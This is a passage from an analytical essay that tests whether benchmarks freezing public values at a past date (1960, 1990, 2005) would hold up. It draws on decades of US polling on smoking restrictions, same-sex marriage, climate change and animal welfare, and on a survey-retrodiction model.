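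A system with 1990 values and current facts would have behaved differently depending on which explanation is right. If the public was only slow to draw the conclusion, the system might have recommended restaurant bans before most people wanted them. If the public came to care less about smokers' liberty, the system would have kept recommending smoking sections after most people had rejected them. The surveys don't show which would have happened, because no trend series measured h and ℓ separately from views on particular bans.

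A further difficulty is that overall support for restrictions depends on how many people smoke. In 1964, 34% of smokers and 65% of nonsmokers wanted smoking allowed in fewer places. At those rates, overall support is 52% if 42% of the population smokes, but 62% if 9% does. A developer could treat the number of smokers as a fact and update it, or treat the original 52% as the public's values and keep it. Either choice is defensible, but the results differ by 10 points even though neither group's views have changed.

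A developer freezing values in 1960 would have had even less survey evidence, because surveys on the dangers of secondhand smoke didn't begin until the 1970s. In one of the closest early findings, from 1966, 92% of adults thought an employer had the right to tell employees when or where they could smoke on the job. A system reasoning from that answer could have defended an employer who banned smoking at work, but it would have had much less basis for supporting a law that required every employer to ban it.

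## A benchmark set in 1990: same-sex relationships and marriage

A developer looking in 1990 for Americans' views on same-sex marriage would have found very little polling. The General Social Survey had asked about it once, in 1988, and Gallup didn't ask until 1996. There was more polling on whether gay relationships should be legal, but the answers depended heavily on what interviewers had asked just before.

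### What surveys had asked by 1990

The 1988 question asked how far people agreed that "Homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another". Smith (2011), in *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, reports that 11% agreed and 68% disagreed, most of them strongly. The survey did not ask the question again until 2004, when 30% agreed. Agreement rose to 39% in 2008 and 46% in 2010, when supporters outnumbered opponents for the first time. AP-NORC's *Same-Sex Marriage and Gay Rights* reports 48% for 2012 and 56% for 2014, the first majority in that series.

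A 1989 telephone poll for Time magazine found 23% in favour of legal marriage for same-sex couples, about twice the 1988 figure, although opposition was nearly the same at 69%. The General Social Survey let people answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed, and 14% did. Some of them would probably have said yes to a yes-or-no question.

A 1990 benchmark could have drawn on more surveys about related issues. The figures below come from Smith, AP-NORC, and Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Rights* trend tables.

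| Question | Entry in a 1990 benchmark | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people should have equal job opportunities | 71% yes, 18% no (October 1989) | 93% yes (2019) |
| Gay relations should be legal, asked after the job question | 47% yes, 36% no (October 1989) | 83% yes (2019) |
| Gay relations should be legal, asked without the job question | 35% yes, 56% no (July 1988) | 73% yes (2019) |
| Schools should hire gay people to teach young children | 42% yes, 48% no (October 1989) | 81% yes (2019) |
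| Sex between two adults of the same sex is always wrong | 73% (1990) | 44% (2010) |
| Same-sex couples should have the right to marry | 11% agree, 68% disagree (1988) | 56% agree (2014) |

(Part of the rise on teachers comes from a change of words. In May 2005, 54% would have hired "homosexuals" to teach in elementary schools, while 64% would have hired gays and lesbians.)

If the General Social Survey had not asked about marriage in 1988, the benchmark might well have lacked a question on it, and a system would have had to guess the public's view from the other rows. Those rows support conflicting guesses. Someone reasoning from support for equal job opportunities could have concluded that the public would let gay couples marry, while someone reasoning from moral disapproval would have concluded the opposite. The second guess would have matched public opinion in 1990 but not in 2014.

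The trend up to 1990 didn't suggest that a change was coming either. The share who called gay sex always wrong stayed between 66% and 75% from 1973 to 1991, then fell by ten points in two years. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) dates the start of the change to 1992 and finds it in every birth cohort. His two explanations are that Bill Clinton promised gay rights in his presidential campaign that year, when political and religious leaders had been uniformly hostile, and that many gay people came out to friends and family during the 1990s.

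If the second explanation is right, people's knowledge changed as well as their values. Many people surveyed in 1988 knew someone gay without realizing it. A supporter of a values freeze could treat what they later learned as a new fact, like the research on smoking. But it is hard to say which fact a developer would have updated, because learning that a friend is gay can change how someone feels about gay people without correcting any belief that a pollster had recorded.

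### The apparent fall in the AIDS years

Opinion in Gallup's polls seems to have turned sharply against gay people during the AIDS epidemic. When Gallup first asked in 1977 whether gay relations between consenting adults should be legal, the public split 43% to 43%. Support was 44% in November 1985, fell to 32% in July 1986, and stayed between 33% and 35% through July 1988. By October 1989 it was 47%. Gallup has suggested the conservative climate of the 1980s as a possible reason for the drop, and fear of AIDS is another obvious candidate. The Supreme Court had also upheld a state's ban on gay sex at the end of June 1986, just before the first low reading.

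Most of the fall probably comes from the order of the questions. In 1977, 1982, 1985 and 1989, interviewers asked whether gay people should have equal job opportunities before asking about legality. In 1986, 1987 and 1988 they didn't ask the job question first. Support was 43%, 45%, 44% and 47% in the polls that began with the job question, and 32%, 33%, 33% and 35% in those that didn't, so it fell little within either set. In May 2019 Gallup tested both versions in separate polls and found 83% support with the job question first and 73% without it. A difference of that size would account for most of the 12-point drop in 1986.

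Some of the hardening seems to have been real. Between 1982 and 1985, with the job question asked first both times, opposition to legality rose from 39% to 47%. The share of General Social Survey respondents who said gay sex was always wrong also rose, from 71% in 1980 to 75% in 1987, before slipping to 73% in 1990. These changes are much smaller than the one in Gallup's headline figures.

For a benchmark, the order of the survey questions matters more than the AIDS epidemic. A developer who used Gallup's latest reading in 1990 would have recorded more people in favor of legal gay relationships than against, while one who used the July 1988 reading would have recorded a clear majority against. A system that held to the 1988 reading could have treated gay relationships as something the law should punish, because interviewers happened to leave out a question.

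### From 27% to 71%

Gallup first asked about same-sex marriage in March 1996, when it asked whether the law should recognise marriages "between homosexuals" as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages. The figures in the table below, from Gallup (2026), are fairly comparable because interviewers always asked other questions about gay rights or relations before the marriage question.

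| Date of survey | Should be valid | Should not be valid | The law at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 27% | 68% | Congress bars federal recognition later that year |
| February 1999 | 35% | 62% | |
| May 2004 | 42% | 55% | Massachusetts begins same-sex marriages that month |
| August 2005 | 37% | 59% | |
| May 2008 | 40% | 56% | Two states allow the marriages by the end of the year |
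| May 2010 | 44% | 53% | |
| May 2011 | 53% | 45% | |
| December 2011 | 48% | 48% | |
| May 2012 | 50% | 48% | |
| May 2015 | 60% | 37% | The Supreme Court legalises the marriages nationally in June |
| July 2015 | 58% | 40% | |
| May 2022 | 71% | 28% | Congress writes federal recognition into law in December |

Support for same-sex marriage peaked at 71% in 2022. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* notes that it reached that level again in 2023. By May 2026 it had slipped to 65%. Support took 26 years to rise 44 points to its 2022 peak, while approval of interracial marriage took 29 years, from 1968 to 1997, to rise by the same amount.

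The Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in Obergefell v. Hodges in 2015, four years after Gallup first found majority support for it. Support hardly changed in the weeks after the ruling. With interracial marriage, the Court had acted decades before most people approved.

An earlier ruling may have set support back for a while. In June 2003, the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state laws against gay sex in Lawrence v. Texas. Gallup had found 59% of the public in favour of legality in May, but only 48% in late July. In polls that didn't ask other gay-rights questions first, support for same-sex marriage fell from 39% in the days after the ruling to 31% in December, after the highest court of Massachusetts had ruled in favour of such marriages. A developer who froze values at the end of 2003 would therefore have locked in public opinion at a low point.

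Adding the law to the benchmark would have made little difference in 1990, because no state allowed same-sex couples to marry. Election results wouldn't have helped either. Rosenfeld recounts that by 2008 supporters of same-sex marriage had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row, and several scholars thought that campaigning for it was likely to backfire. Because surveys, laws, referendum results and expert opinion roughly agreed, checking the benchmark against other evidence would only have made a developer more confident in it.

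### Three readings in 2005

Gallup asked about same-sex marriage three times in 2005 and got noticeably different results.

| Dates | Should be valid | Should not be valid | No opinion | People asked | Other gay-rights questions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 March | 28% | 68% | 4% | half the sample (443) | no |
| 29 April–1 May | 39% | 56% | 5% | full sample | no |
| 22–25 August | 37% | 59% | 4% | full sample | yes |

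The question's wording was probably not the cause. The March question, as printed by Baptist Press, asked about "marriages between homosexuals". Gallup used the same phrase in the August poll and in reporting the spring one. In May 2006, Gallup tested the phrase by giving each half of a sample a different wording. It found that 39% supported marriages between "homosexuals" and 42% supported marriages between "same-sex couples", and called the results similar.

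Sampling error explains part of the 11-point gap between March and late April. The March poll surveyed 443 people, which gives it a margin of error of almost 5 points. But chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large between samples of these sizes. Opinion may have moved in those six weeks, or one of the polls may have been unusual in a way its published figures don't show.

Earlier questions about gay rights may have raised the August figure. In 2004, support was 42% in May, when such questions came first, but 33% in March and 32% in July, when they didn't. If they also added 9 or 10 points in 2005, August's 37% would have been about 28% without them, which would match the March reading and make late April the outlier. But the ten polls without such questions that Gallup lists between 2000 and 2005 average 34%, almost exactly halfway between the March and late April readings.

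The Washington Times (2005) reported the March 2005 result as record opposition and compared it with Gallup's May 2004 poll, in which 42% had supported recognition. This implied that support had fallen 14 points in under a year, but in the May poll the question on recognition had followed other gay-rights questions. Compared with the polls of March and July 2004, which like the March 2005 poll had no such questions first, support had fallen only 4 or 5 points.

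A distribution benchmark would have recorded support at 28%, 39% or 37%, depending on the poll. A system that varied its answers to match those shares would have backed marriage for about one same-sex couple in four under the March figure (28%) and two in five under the late April figure (39%). That difference would have mattered to the couples, but all three figures are far below the 71% support recorded in 2022. The March figure is 43 points lower, and the late April figure is 32 points lower.

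Each time, a majority benchmark would have recorded that the law should not recognise these marriages. Six years later, Gallup found a majority in favour of recognition. The two sides were level again in December 2011, but support was back at 50% by May 2012 and has stayed above that since. Each of the three readings would therefore have aligned the system with a position that lost its majority within about seven years, and a better poll in 2005 wouldn't have prevented this.

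Including civil unions as an option might have done more. Baptist News Global's *Poll shows rebound in support for same-sex unions in U.S* (2005) reports that in July 2005 Pew found 53% in favour of civil unions, which carry many of the benefits of marriage. A system following a benchmark with that result would have supported this compromise, which gave gay couples legal recognition under another name. Support also depended on the order of the questions. Gallup found 54% support for civil unions when it asked about them after marriage, but only 40% the previous July, when it asked about them alone.

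Opponents of same-sex marriage could also have chosen a favourable question. The March 2005 poll found 57% in favour of a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage. According to Pew Research Center, a CBS News poll found 60% support for an amendment that would allow marriage only between a man and a woman. An earlier CBS News poll found 51% support when the wording made clear that the amendment would outlaw marriages between people of the same sex.

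Question wording matters most when opinion is nearly even. Christianity Today's *Same Sex Marriage Polls Its All in How You Ask* (2011) reported that two Pew polls taken a few weeks apart in 2011 found 53% and 45% support. The first asked whether same-sex marriage should be legal or illegal, and the second asked whether people favoured or opposed allowing it. A developer choosing that year as a freeze date could have recorded a majority in favour or a narrow lead for opponents, depending on the question. In 2005, by contrast, opposition to same-sex marriage was strong enough that every wording Gallup tried found a majority against it.

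### Estimating answers that nobody collected

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) presents a method, called retrodiction, for estimating how people would have answered a question in years when a survey left it out. Kim and Lee trained a model on the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021, reducing each answer to yes or no.

The model estimates how one person would answer one question in one year by combining three lists of 50 numbers, one each for the question, the person and the year. Alpaca-7B, a fairly small language model, processes the question's wording, and a further layer condenses its output into the first list. The other two lists start out random. Training adjusts the person's list to fit their answers to other questions, and the year's list to fit everyone's answers in that year.

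The model then joins the three lists into one list of 150 numbers, x₀, and passes it through a series of steps of the form

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

where Wₗ and bₗ are weights that the model learns, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The multiplication lets each input change the effect of the others. Being religious, for example, can matter more for an answer about marriage than for one about taxes, and it can matter more in 1990 than in 2010. Further layers turn the result into a probability that the person would have agreed. A weighted average over everyone interviewed that year gives an estimate for the country.

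Same-sex marriage is one of the main examples. One version of the survey question appeared only between 2006 and 2018, so the model has to estimate the answers for earlier years. For 1990, it uses what people surveyed that year said about subjects such as premarital sex, abortion and religion, and what later respondents with similar views said about marriage.

Kim and Lee first checked the method by hiding the answers for about a tenth of the question and year combinations and having the model fill them in. Given one person who agreed and one who disagreed, the model rated the person who agreed as more likely to agree 86% of the time. Its national estimates were within 5 points of the true figure in 74% of cases. Most of the hidden years fell between two years for which the model had real answers, which makes the task easier. For years before the first available answers, as with marriage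 in 1990, the average error was 4.6 points.

They then compared the estimates with other organisations' polls from the Roper Center's archive. In 624 cases where the General Social Survey hadn't asked a question but another pollster had, the model's estimates differed from the outside polls by 12 points on average. The survey's actual results differed from matching outside polls by 11 points, so the model does nearly as well as a real round of the survey. The comparison is still too coarse to choose between figures like the 28% and 39% for 2005.

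On same-sex marriage the estimates followed the outside polls closely, but the earliest of those polls dates from 1992, so none of them tests the estimate for 1990. The model's data also included an almost identical question, worded with "should", that interviewers had asked in 1988. Kim and Lee showed that accuracy barely fell when they removed the 50 questions whose answers correlated most strongly with the marriage question, but the near-duplicate was not among those 50. The success on marriage may therefore be weaker evidence of accuracy on questions that have no close match in the survey.

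Small changes in wording also affected the estimates. Across all respondents and years, the model's average estimate of agreement was 37% for the statement that homosexual couples "have" the right to marry and 28% for the statement that they "should have" it. Part of that gap may reflect the very low support in 1988, when only the "should have" version was used.

The method does much worse on questions that the survey has never asked. Only 17.5% of those estimates fell within 5 points of the true figure, and about a third fell within 10. When a question has appeared in at least one year, the model can learn from real answers what sort of person agrees with it and roughly how many do. Otherwise, it must rely on the wording alone. A separate test showed that the model depends heavily on its information about the questions. It did little better than guessing when Kim and Lee scrambled the numbers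 representing the questions, but scrambling the years made almost no difference.

Even the questions in this test resembled others the survey had asked, so the results may overstate how accurate predictions would be on new subjects. Alpaca-7B is far behind current language models, and the larger models Kim and Lee tried did better at this task, so a newer one might narrow the gap. But newer models have also learned from more text written after the freeze date, and Kim and Lee mention the concern that recent text can make language models less accurate about past opinions.

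### Whether estimates could repair a benchmark

A developer in 1990 couldn't have used retrodiction on a question that pollsters had not yet asked, because the method needs real answers from another year. The developer would have faced the harder task of predicting answers to a question that had never been asked, at which the model usually fails. Kim and Lee advise against relying directly on their estimates for high-stakes decisions, and choosing the values of a widely used AI system is surely one.

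The method is more useful in hindsight, because someone running a retrospective test today could use it to fill many of the gaps in a 1990 benchmark. An error of 5 points wouldn't matter where opinion was as one-sided as it was on same-sex marriage. It would matter on whether gay relations should be legal, because the order of the questions changed which answer led.

It could also help a developer who builds a 2022 benchmark in 2026. If pollsters first asked about an issue in 2024, the developer could estimate how the people surveyed in 2022 would have answered. But the model would learn the link between that issue and people's other opinions from answers given after chatbots had spread, so the estimates could include some of the influence that the freeze is supposed to exclude. The effect might be small if the issue is closely tied to questions asked in 2022, but nobody has measured it.

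The estimates would also work less well as a benchmark for the distribution of opinion than for the majority view. The model understates how much people within the same group disagree, and it is less accurate for racial minorities, people with less income and education, and those who don't identify with a party. A developer could mark estimated entries as uncertain and have the system defer to people more on those questions, which seems better than leaving the entries blank or treating estimates as survey results. On same-sex marriage, though, an accurate estimate for 1990 would only have confirmed that most Americans opposed it.

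## A benchmark set in 2005: climate change and the treatment of animals

Most Americans came to oppose the view of marriage that an early benchmark would have recorded, and they gave up their earlier preference for smoking sections in restaurants. Climate change and the treatment of animals are weaker examples for a critic of the values freeze. National opinion on global warming has fluctuated since 1989 without changing sides, while Democrats and Republicans have moved far apart. Opinion on medical testing on animals has changed a lot, but opinion on other questions about animals has changed much less.

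### Before pollsters asked about global warming

A developer freezing values in 1960 would have found no survey on global warming. The American Institute of Physics history *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) dates the first polls to include the subject to the start of the 1980s. In 1981, 38% of American adults said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, the trapping of heat by carbon dioxide and other gases.

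When pollsters described carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere and changing the weather, nearly two-thirds of respondents called the problem somewhat or very serious. According to AIP, most of them would never have raised the subject themselves, and few knew that the risk came mainly from burning fossil fuels. In a survey of Canadians, about equal numbers blamed industrial pollution, nuclear tests and space exploration for climate change.

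Kasperson's *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness* cites polls in which 12% of Americans called the greenhouse effect a very serious problem in 1982 and 24% did in 1986, after interviewers had explained it. In a Roper poll from the winter of 1987–88, the figure was 33%, but the greenhouse effect still ranked only 24th out of 28 environmental hazards. In the hot summer of 1988, a few scientists warned publicly that rapid warming might be close, and most people heard about it.

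A missing question can therefore become an entry in the benchmark before the public has much of an opinion. A developer who froze values in 1985 could have recorded that most Americans took global warming seriously, based on answers that many people had made up on the spot. The same benchmark would have included views on abortion or the death penalty that people had held for years. Recording how many respondents had heard of each issue would help, because the system could then give less weight to opinions on issues that were new to most people.

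### Worry since 1989

Gallup has the longest series. Its interviewers read out a list of environmental problems and ask people how much they personally worry about each. The figures up to 2020 come from a trend table that Gallup published in 2021, and the latest come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Date of survey | A great deal | A fair amount | Only a little | Not at all |
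|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | 35% | 28% | 18% | 12% |
| April 1990 | 30% | 27% | 20% | 16% |
| October 1997 | 24% | 26% | 29% | 17% |
| April 2000 | 40% | 32% | 15% | 12% |
| March 2004 | 26% | 25% | 28% | 19% |
| March 2006 | 36% | 26% | 21% | 15% |
| March 2011 | 25% | 26% | 20% | 28% |
| March 2017 | 45% | 21% | 18% | 16% |
| March 2020 | 46% | 19% | 15% | 19% |
| March 2026 | 44% | 22% | 12% | 23% |

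The share who worry a great deal was lowest in 1997, at 24%, and almost as low in 2011, at 25%. Since 2017 it has been at least 40% every year except 2023, when it was 39%.

Whether this counts as a change depends on the years compared. The share rose by 14 points from 1990 to 2026, which is a partial shift, but by 4 points from 2000 to 2026, which is within survey error. A test run in 2010, when 28% worried a great deal, would have shown no change since 1990. In 2008, Gallup reported "no consistent increase in worry" over almost two decades.

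Americans who worry a great deal about climate change have never been a majority. The share who worry at least a fair amount was 57% in 1990 and 66% in 2026, and it never fell below half in between. A majority benchmark set in 1990 would therefore still match the public today, whichever of the two definitions of worry the developer had picked.

A distribution benchmark would instead have registered a shift toward strong views in both directions. Between 1990 and 2026, the share who don't worry at all rose from 16% to 23%, while the share giving either of the two middle answers fell from 47% to 34%.

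Individual readings also vary for reasons that have little to do with values. In 1999, worry was 28% in mid-March and 34% in mid-April. The 1990 figure is 5 points below those for 1989 and 1991. Gallup reports that solid majorities noticed an unusually warm winter in 2012, 2016 and 2017, and that worry in each of those years was at least 5 points higher than the year before. A developer who froze public values in spring would therefore have captured some of the weather's effect on opinion as well.

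Different answer choices can also produce very different figures. About a month after Gallup's poll, Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change in the American Mind*, asked Americans how worried they were. Only 29% said "very worried", compared with 44% who told Gallup "a great deal". But 66% were at least somewhat worried, the same as Gallup's total for its top two answers. The combined figure looks safer to use in a benchmark.

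### The gap in 2005

Gallup skipped the worry question in 2005. The figure was 26% in March 2004 and 36% in March 2006. Of the ten environmental worries Gallup compared, worry about global warming rose the most over those two years. A developer freezing values in 2005 would have had to use the 2004 figure, which may already have been well out of date. Kim and Lee's statistical method for filling gaps has a typical error of about 5 points, so it might not have done much better than taking the midpoint.

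Gallup did ask other questions about global warming in March 2005, and most of the answers went through a large swing afterwards.

| Answer | 2005 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects have already begun | 54% | 50% | 61% |
| The effects will never happen | 9% | 19% | 14% |
| The news exaggerates the seriousness | 31% | 48% | 32% |
| The news underestimates it | 35% | 25% | 44% |
| Human activity is the main cause of warming | 58% (from 2006) | 50% | 64% |

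The share who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose by 17 points in five years and then fell almost all the way back. In the terms of the retrospective test this is a return. A system following the 2005 benchmark would have disagreed with the public in 2010 and agreed with it again, on this question, in 2026. (The latest movement may owe something to the public reacting against the policies of the party in power.)

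Over the first five years, updating would have been worse than freezing, at least if the system had taken its facts from the public. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called the evidence of warming "unequivocal". A system that developers realigned to the public every year would have become more doubtful about warming as the scientific case grew stronger. Taking its facts from research, as in the smoking case, would have avoided this.

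Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, mentions several possible causes of the dip: the recession, a snowy winter in Washington, and leaked emails that sceptics used to accuse climate scientists of manipulating data. But worry about air and water pollution fell at about the same time, and neither the snow nor the emails gave people a reason to worry less about that. Guber therefore looks for causes that are not specific to climate change, such as the economy and the political mood.

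### One average, two parties

In 2001, 61% of Americans attributed global warming to human activity and 33% to natural changes. In 2026 the figures were 64% and 33%. The scoring used here treats this as no change in 25 years, although two large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the national figures.

| Share blaming human activity | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% |
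| Independents | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% |
| All adults | 61% | 64% |

The gap between the parties grew from 20 points to 62. The majority view among Republicans reversed, although the 2001 majority was so narrow that it could have been due to sampling error.

Guber compared three Gallup surveys, from 1990, 2000 and 2010, to find out when this kind of division appeared. In 1990, Democrats, independents and Republicans were almost equally worried about global warming. By 2000, Republicans had begun to worry less than the others, and by 2010 the gap was wide. The same happened, less strongly, with air pollution, rainforests and toxic waste.

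To measure the change, Guber added up each person's worry about six environmental problems, scoring each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal), which gives a scale from 0 to 18. A regression then estimated how much party and ideology mattered once age, education, income, race and gender were held equal. Both political variables run from 1 to 3, so a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican are two steps apart on each, and the predicted difference between them is

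2 × (b₁ + b₂)

where b₁ is the effect of one step in party and b₂ the effect of one step in ideology. For 2010 this is 2 × (0.96 + 1.27), or about 4.5 points. For 2000 it is 2.1 points, and for 1990 only 1.0. The political divide roughly doubled in each decade.

Even so, politics left most of the variation between people unexplained. Guber's full model accounted for 2% of it in 1990 and 16% in 2010. Many Republicans still worried about the environment in 2010, and many Democrats didn't.

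Democrats and Republicans who said they understood global warming disagreed about it most. In 2010, Democrats who claimed a good understanding worried more than other Democrats, while Republicans who claimed one worried less than other Republicans. Guber concludes that people pick up their party's position as they learn about the issue. That is plausible, but one survey can't show which came first, because people who already have a strong view may be more likely to say they understand the subject. Krosnick and colleagues had also found the opposite pattern in the late 1990s, when people who knew little about global warming moved most towards their party's position.

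Some of the growing gap between the parties may not come from anyone changing their mind about the climate. If people who doubted global warming became Republicans and people who worried about it left the party, the parties would move apart while the national average stayed the same. The steady national figure on causes fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with people in the two parties changing their minds in opposite directions. Surveys that interview different people each time can't distinguish between the two explanations.

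### What a single figure would represent

In 1990, 30% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming, and the share was roughly the same among supporters of both parties. By 2004 it was 32% among Democrats and 13% among Republicans, judging by the changes Gallup reported in 2007. By March 2006 the figures were 49% and 16%. A freeze in 2005 would have come in the middle of one of the fastest periods of separation between the parties.

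The national figure of 44% in 2026 is close to the 45% that independents have averaged over the past decade. Only 6% of Republicans worry a great deal, a record low, while Democrats have averaged 69% since 2017. A system that aimed at the national figure would seem alarmist to Republicans and complacent to Democrats.

A benchmark could record each party's views separately. The system would then have to learn or guess a user's politics before answering, and it would be repeating their own party's opinion to them. Its designers would also need to decide how to handle changes in a party's membership, because "what Republicans think" refers to a somewhat different group of people in 2026 than it did in 1990.

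Someone who thinks that politicians and lobbyists divided the public could prefer the 1990 figure as less distorted because it predates the split, much as supporters of a 2022 freeze want answers from before chatbots. But a system that followed the 1990 figure would now treat climate change as a greater concern than Republicans do and a lesser one than Democrats do, and it would be hard to present that position as the public's values. People in 1990 also knew much less about the subject. In early 1992, 22% of Americans told Gallup that they did not understand global warming at all, compared with 2% in 2021.

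The agreement of 1990 may also have been shallower than it looks. Guber cites research from the 1990s in which liberals and conservatives worried about the environment about equally but differed when pollsters mentioned taxes, public spending or regulation. Since 1984 Gallup has asked whether protecting the environment should have priority "even at the risk of curbing economic growth". This measures values more directly than asking how much people worry, because worry depends both on how dangerous people think a problem is and on how much importance they give it. A developer would do better to freeze answers to trade-off questions like Gallup's and rely on research to determine how dangerous warming is.

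The benchmark would then exclude the party split over what causes the warming, because that is a question of fact, but would still include the disagreement about what to give up to limit it.

### Medical testing, fur and cloning

In 2001, Gallup started asking about the morality of three uses of animals. *Society's Moral Boundaries Expand Somewhat This Year* (Carroll, 2005) gives the figures that a benchmark set in 2005 would have contained. The 2026 figures for fur and cloning are from Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

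| Share calling it morally acceptable | 2001 | 2005 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical testing on animals | 65% | 66% | 45% |
| Buying and wearing animal fur | 60% | 64% | 57% |
| Cloning animals | 31% | 35% | 27% |

Acceptance of medical testing on animals fell by 21 points. In May 2026, for the first time, more Americans called it wrong (48%) than acceptable (45%). The National Anti-Vivisection Society, which campaigns against experiments on animals, treats this as a milestone in *Public Opinion Reaches a Tipping Point on Animal Testing*. That overstates the result, because a 3-point lead is well within survey error. Gallup described the public as nearly evenly split. Neither side has a majority, so for now this is a partial shift, although an unusually large one.

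Opinion on fur has barely changed by comparison. The 64% in 2005 was the highest figure up to then, so the later fall looks larger against a 2005 benchmark than against a 2001 one. The fall since 2001 is 3 points, which is within survey error. In every year with available figures, most Americans have said that cloning animals is wrong, so a benchmark from any of those years would have recorded that view.

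Fur has lost less support than medical testing, which is hard to explain if Americans simply came to care more about animals, because a coat does far less good than a new drug. Young people's views are also hard to explain that way. *Americans Unruffled by Animal Testing* reported that in 2004, 47% of adults under 30 accepted medical testing, compared with 65% of older adults, but the two groups held similar views on fur. By 2025, according to Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, young adults had become the age group most accepting of fur but were still less accepting of testing than older people.

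Public opinion may have shifted partly because people think the testing is less necessary than it was. NAVS points to newer methods such as organoids, which are small tissues grown from human cells, and to computer models. Someone who always believed that harming animals for medicine was acceptable only when there was no other way could have changed their answer without changing that principle. Gallup's question doesn't cover people's reasons, so this is a guess. If it is right, a system with 2005 values and current facts would have become more critical of animal testing along with the public.

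Generational replacement probably explains some of the fall from 62% in 2004 to 45% now, but less than half. People who were 30 or older in 2004 are now over 50 and make up a little over two-fifths of adults. If 65% of them still accepted testing, and everyone younger accepted it at the 47% rate of young adults in 2004, the national figure would be about 55%, a fall of around 7 points rather than 17. Either many people changed their minds, or those who came of age later were more opposed than the young adults of 2004.

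Republicans and Democrats moved together on the treatment of animals, so the national average is more meaningful than it is for global warming. *Party Lines Shape Views of What's Morally Acceptable* (Carroll, 2005) reported that 71% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats accepted medical testing on animals. That gap of 9 points in 2005 was 8 points in 2026. Republicans were also more accepting of fur, by 19 points in 2005 and 23 points in 2026.

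The choice of country would have mattered more than the date. In spring 2003, Gallup found that 63% of Americans and most Canadians accepted medical testing on animals, while a majority of Britons called it wrong. A developer who froze British opinion that year would have recorded a view that Americans were only beginning to reach 23 years later, and by a narrow margin.

### Equal rights for animals

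In 2003 Gallup offered people three statements about how humans should treat animals: that animals should have "the exact same rights as people" not to be harmed or exploited, that they deserve some protection but people may still use them for human benefit, and that they don't need much protection because they are just animals. Gallup's trend table gives the results for the three years it asked the question.

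| Year | Same rights as people | Some protection | Not much protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 25% | 71% | 3% |
| 2008 | 25% | 72% | 3% |
| 2015 | 32% | 62% | 3% |

Riffkin (2015), in *In U.S., More Say Animals Should Have Same Rights as People*, reports that support for equal rights rose in every major demographic group between 2008 and 2015. However, the overall rise of 7 points is weak evidence of a trend, because it rests on one reading and is only just larger than survey error. In 2015 Gallup put the question to half its sample, 497 people. The margin of error is 5 points for the 2015 result and about 6 for the change since 2008.

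It is also doubtful that a quarter of Americans meant what the statement says. In the 2003 survey, 44% of the people who chose "the exact same rights" opposed a ban on medical research using animals, and 55% opposed a ban on hunting (Gallup, 2003). At most about 11% of the public, then, can have held both that animals have equal rights and that hunting should be illegal. Few people would defend hunting an animal they believed had the same right as a person to be free from harm. Gallup suggested that the general statement made people think of pets, while the question on research made them think of mice and rats.

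A system that took the general statement literally would have given equal rights for animals more than twice the weight that the answers on hunting justify. The specific questions look like the better record because they concern things a law could change. In 2003 the public as a whole opposed banning medical research on animals (64% to 35%), product testing on animals (61% to 38%) and hunting (76% to 22%). Only one proposal had majority support, which was for strict laws on the treatment of farm animals (62% to 35%).

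In 2015, 69% of people were very or somewhat concerned about animals in circuses and 67% about animals in research, but only 54% about livestock and other animals raised for food, even though far more animals are raised for food than are used in circuses or research.

### Farm animals in votes, surveys and meals

Voters in several American states have since passed laws in line with the 2003 majority view on farm animals. In 2002 about 55% of voters in Florida had already approved a ban on crates too small for a pregnant pig to turn around in. Californians voted in 2008, by about 63% to 37%, to require enough room for hens, calves and pregnant pigs to turn around and stretch their limbs. Massachusetts voters passed a similar measure in 2016 with about 78% of the vote. In 2018 Californians voted, again by about 63%, to bar shops from selling eggs, pork and veal from farms anywhere that gave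 animals less space than the law required.

A values freeze in 2005 would not have prevented any of this. The benchmark would have included 62% support for strict farm laws, so a system following it could have recommended the California measure three years before the vote. The states that held these votes aren't typical of the country, but their results are consistent with the early poll.

Voters have been much less willing to end a use of animals than to regulate it. In November 2024, Denver voters rejected bans on slaughterhouses and on the sale of new fur. In Sonoma County, California, voters rejected a ban on large livestock farms by about 85% to 15%. These results fit Gallup's surveys, in which most Americans have always chosen the statement that animals deserve some protection but people may still use them.

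European support for protecting animals looks stronger in surveys. In the European Commission's 2023 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of people in the European Union said that farm animals in their country should have better protection than they had. The figure was 82% in 2015, so this large majority was stable. But the question about "better protection" did not include a price or a particular practice, so people could agree with it while having very different rules in mind.

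Meanwhile, people kept eating meat. The US supply of red meat and poultry was over 200 pounds per person in both 2005 and the early 2020s. Around 5% of Americans call themselves vegetarian, a share that has hardly changed since the late 1990s. Even if every vegetarian in 2003 had chosen equal rights for animals, roughly four in five of those who did would have been meat-eaters.

For most of the public, attitudes and behaviour conflict less than it first appears. Someone who thinks that people may use animals if they treat them decently can eat meat without contradicting themselves. The inconsistency is in buying meat and eggs from farms whose methods they would vote to ban. Even so, a person can sensibly vote for a ban and buy cheap eggs until it passes, because one shopper who pays extra changes almost nothing for the hens, while a law changes the conditions on every farm and makes all the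 other shoppers pay too.

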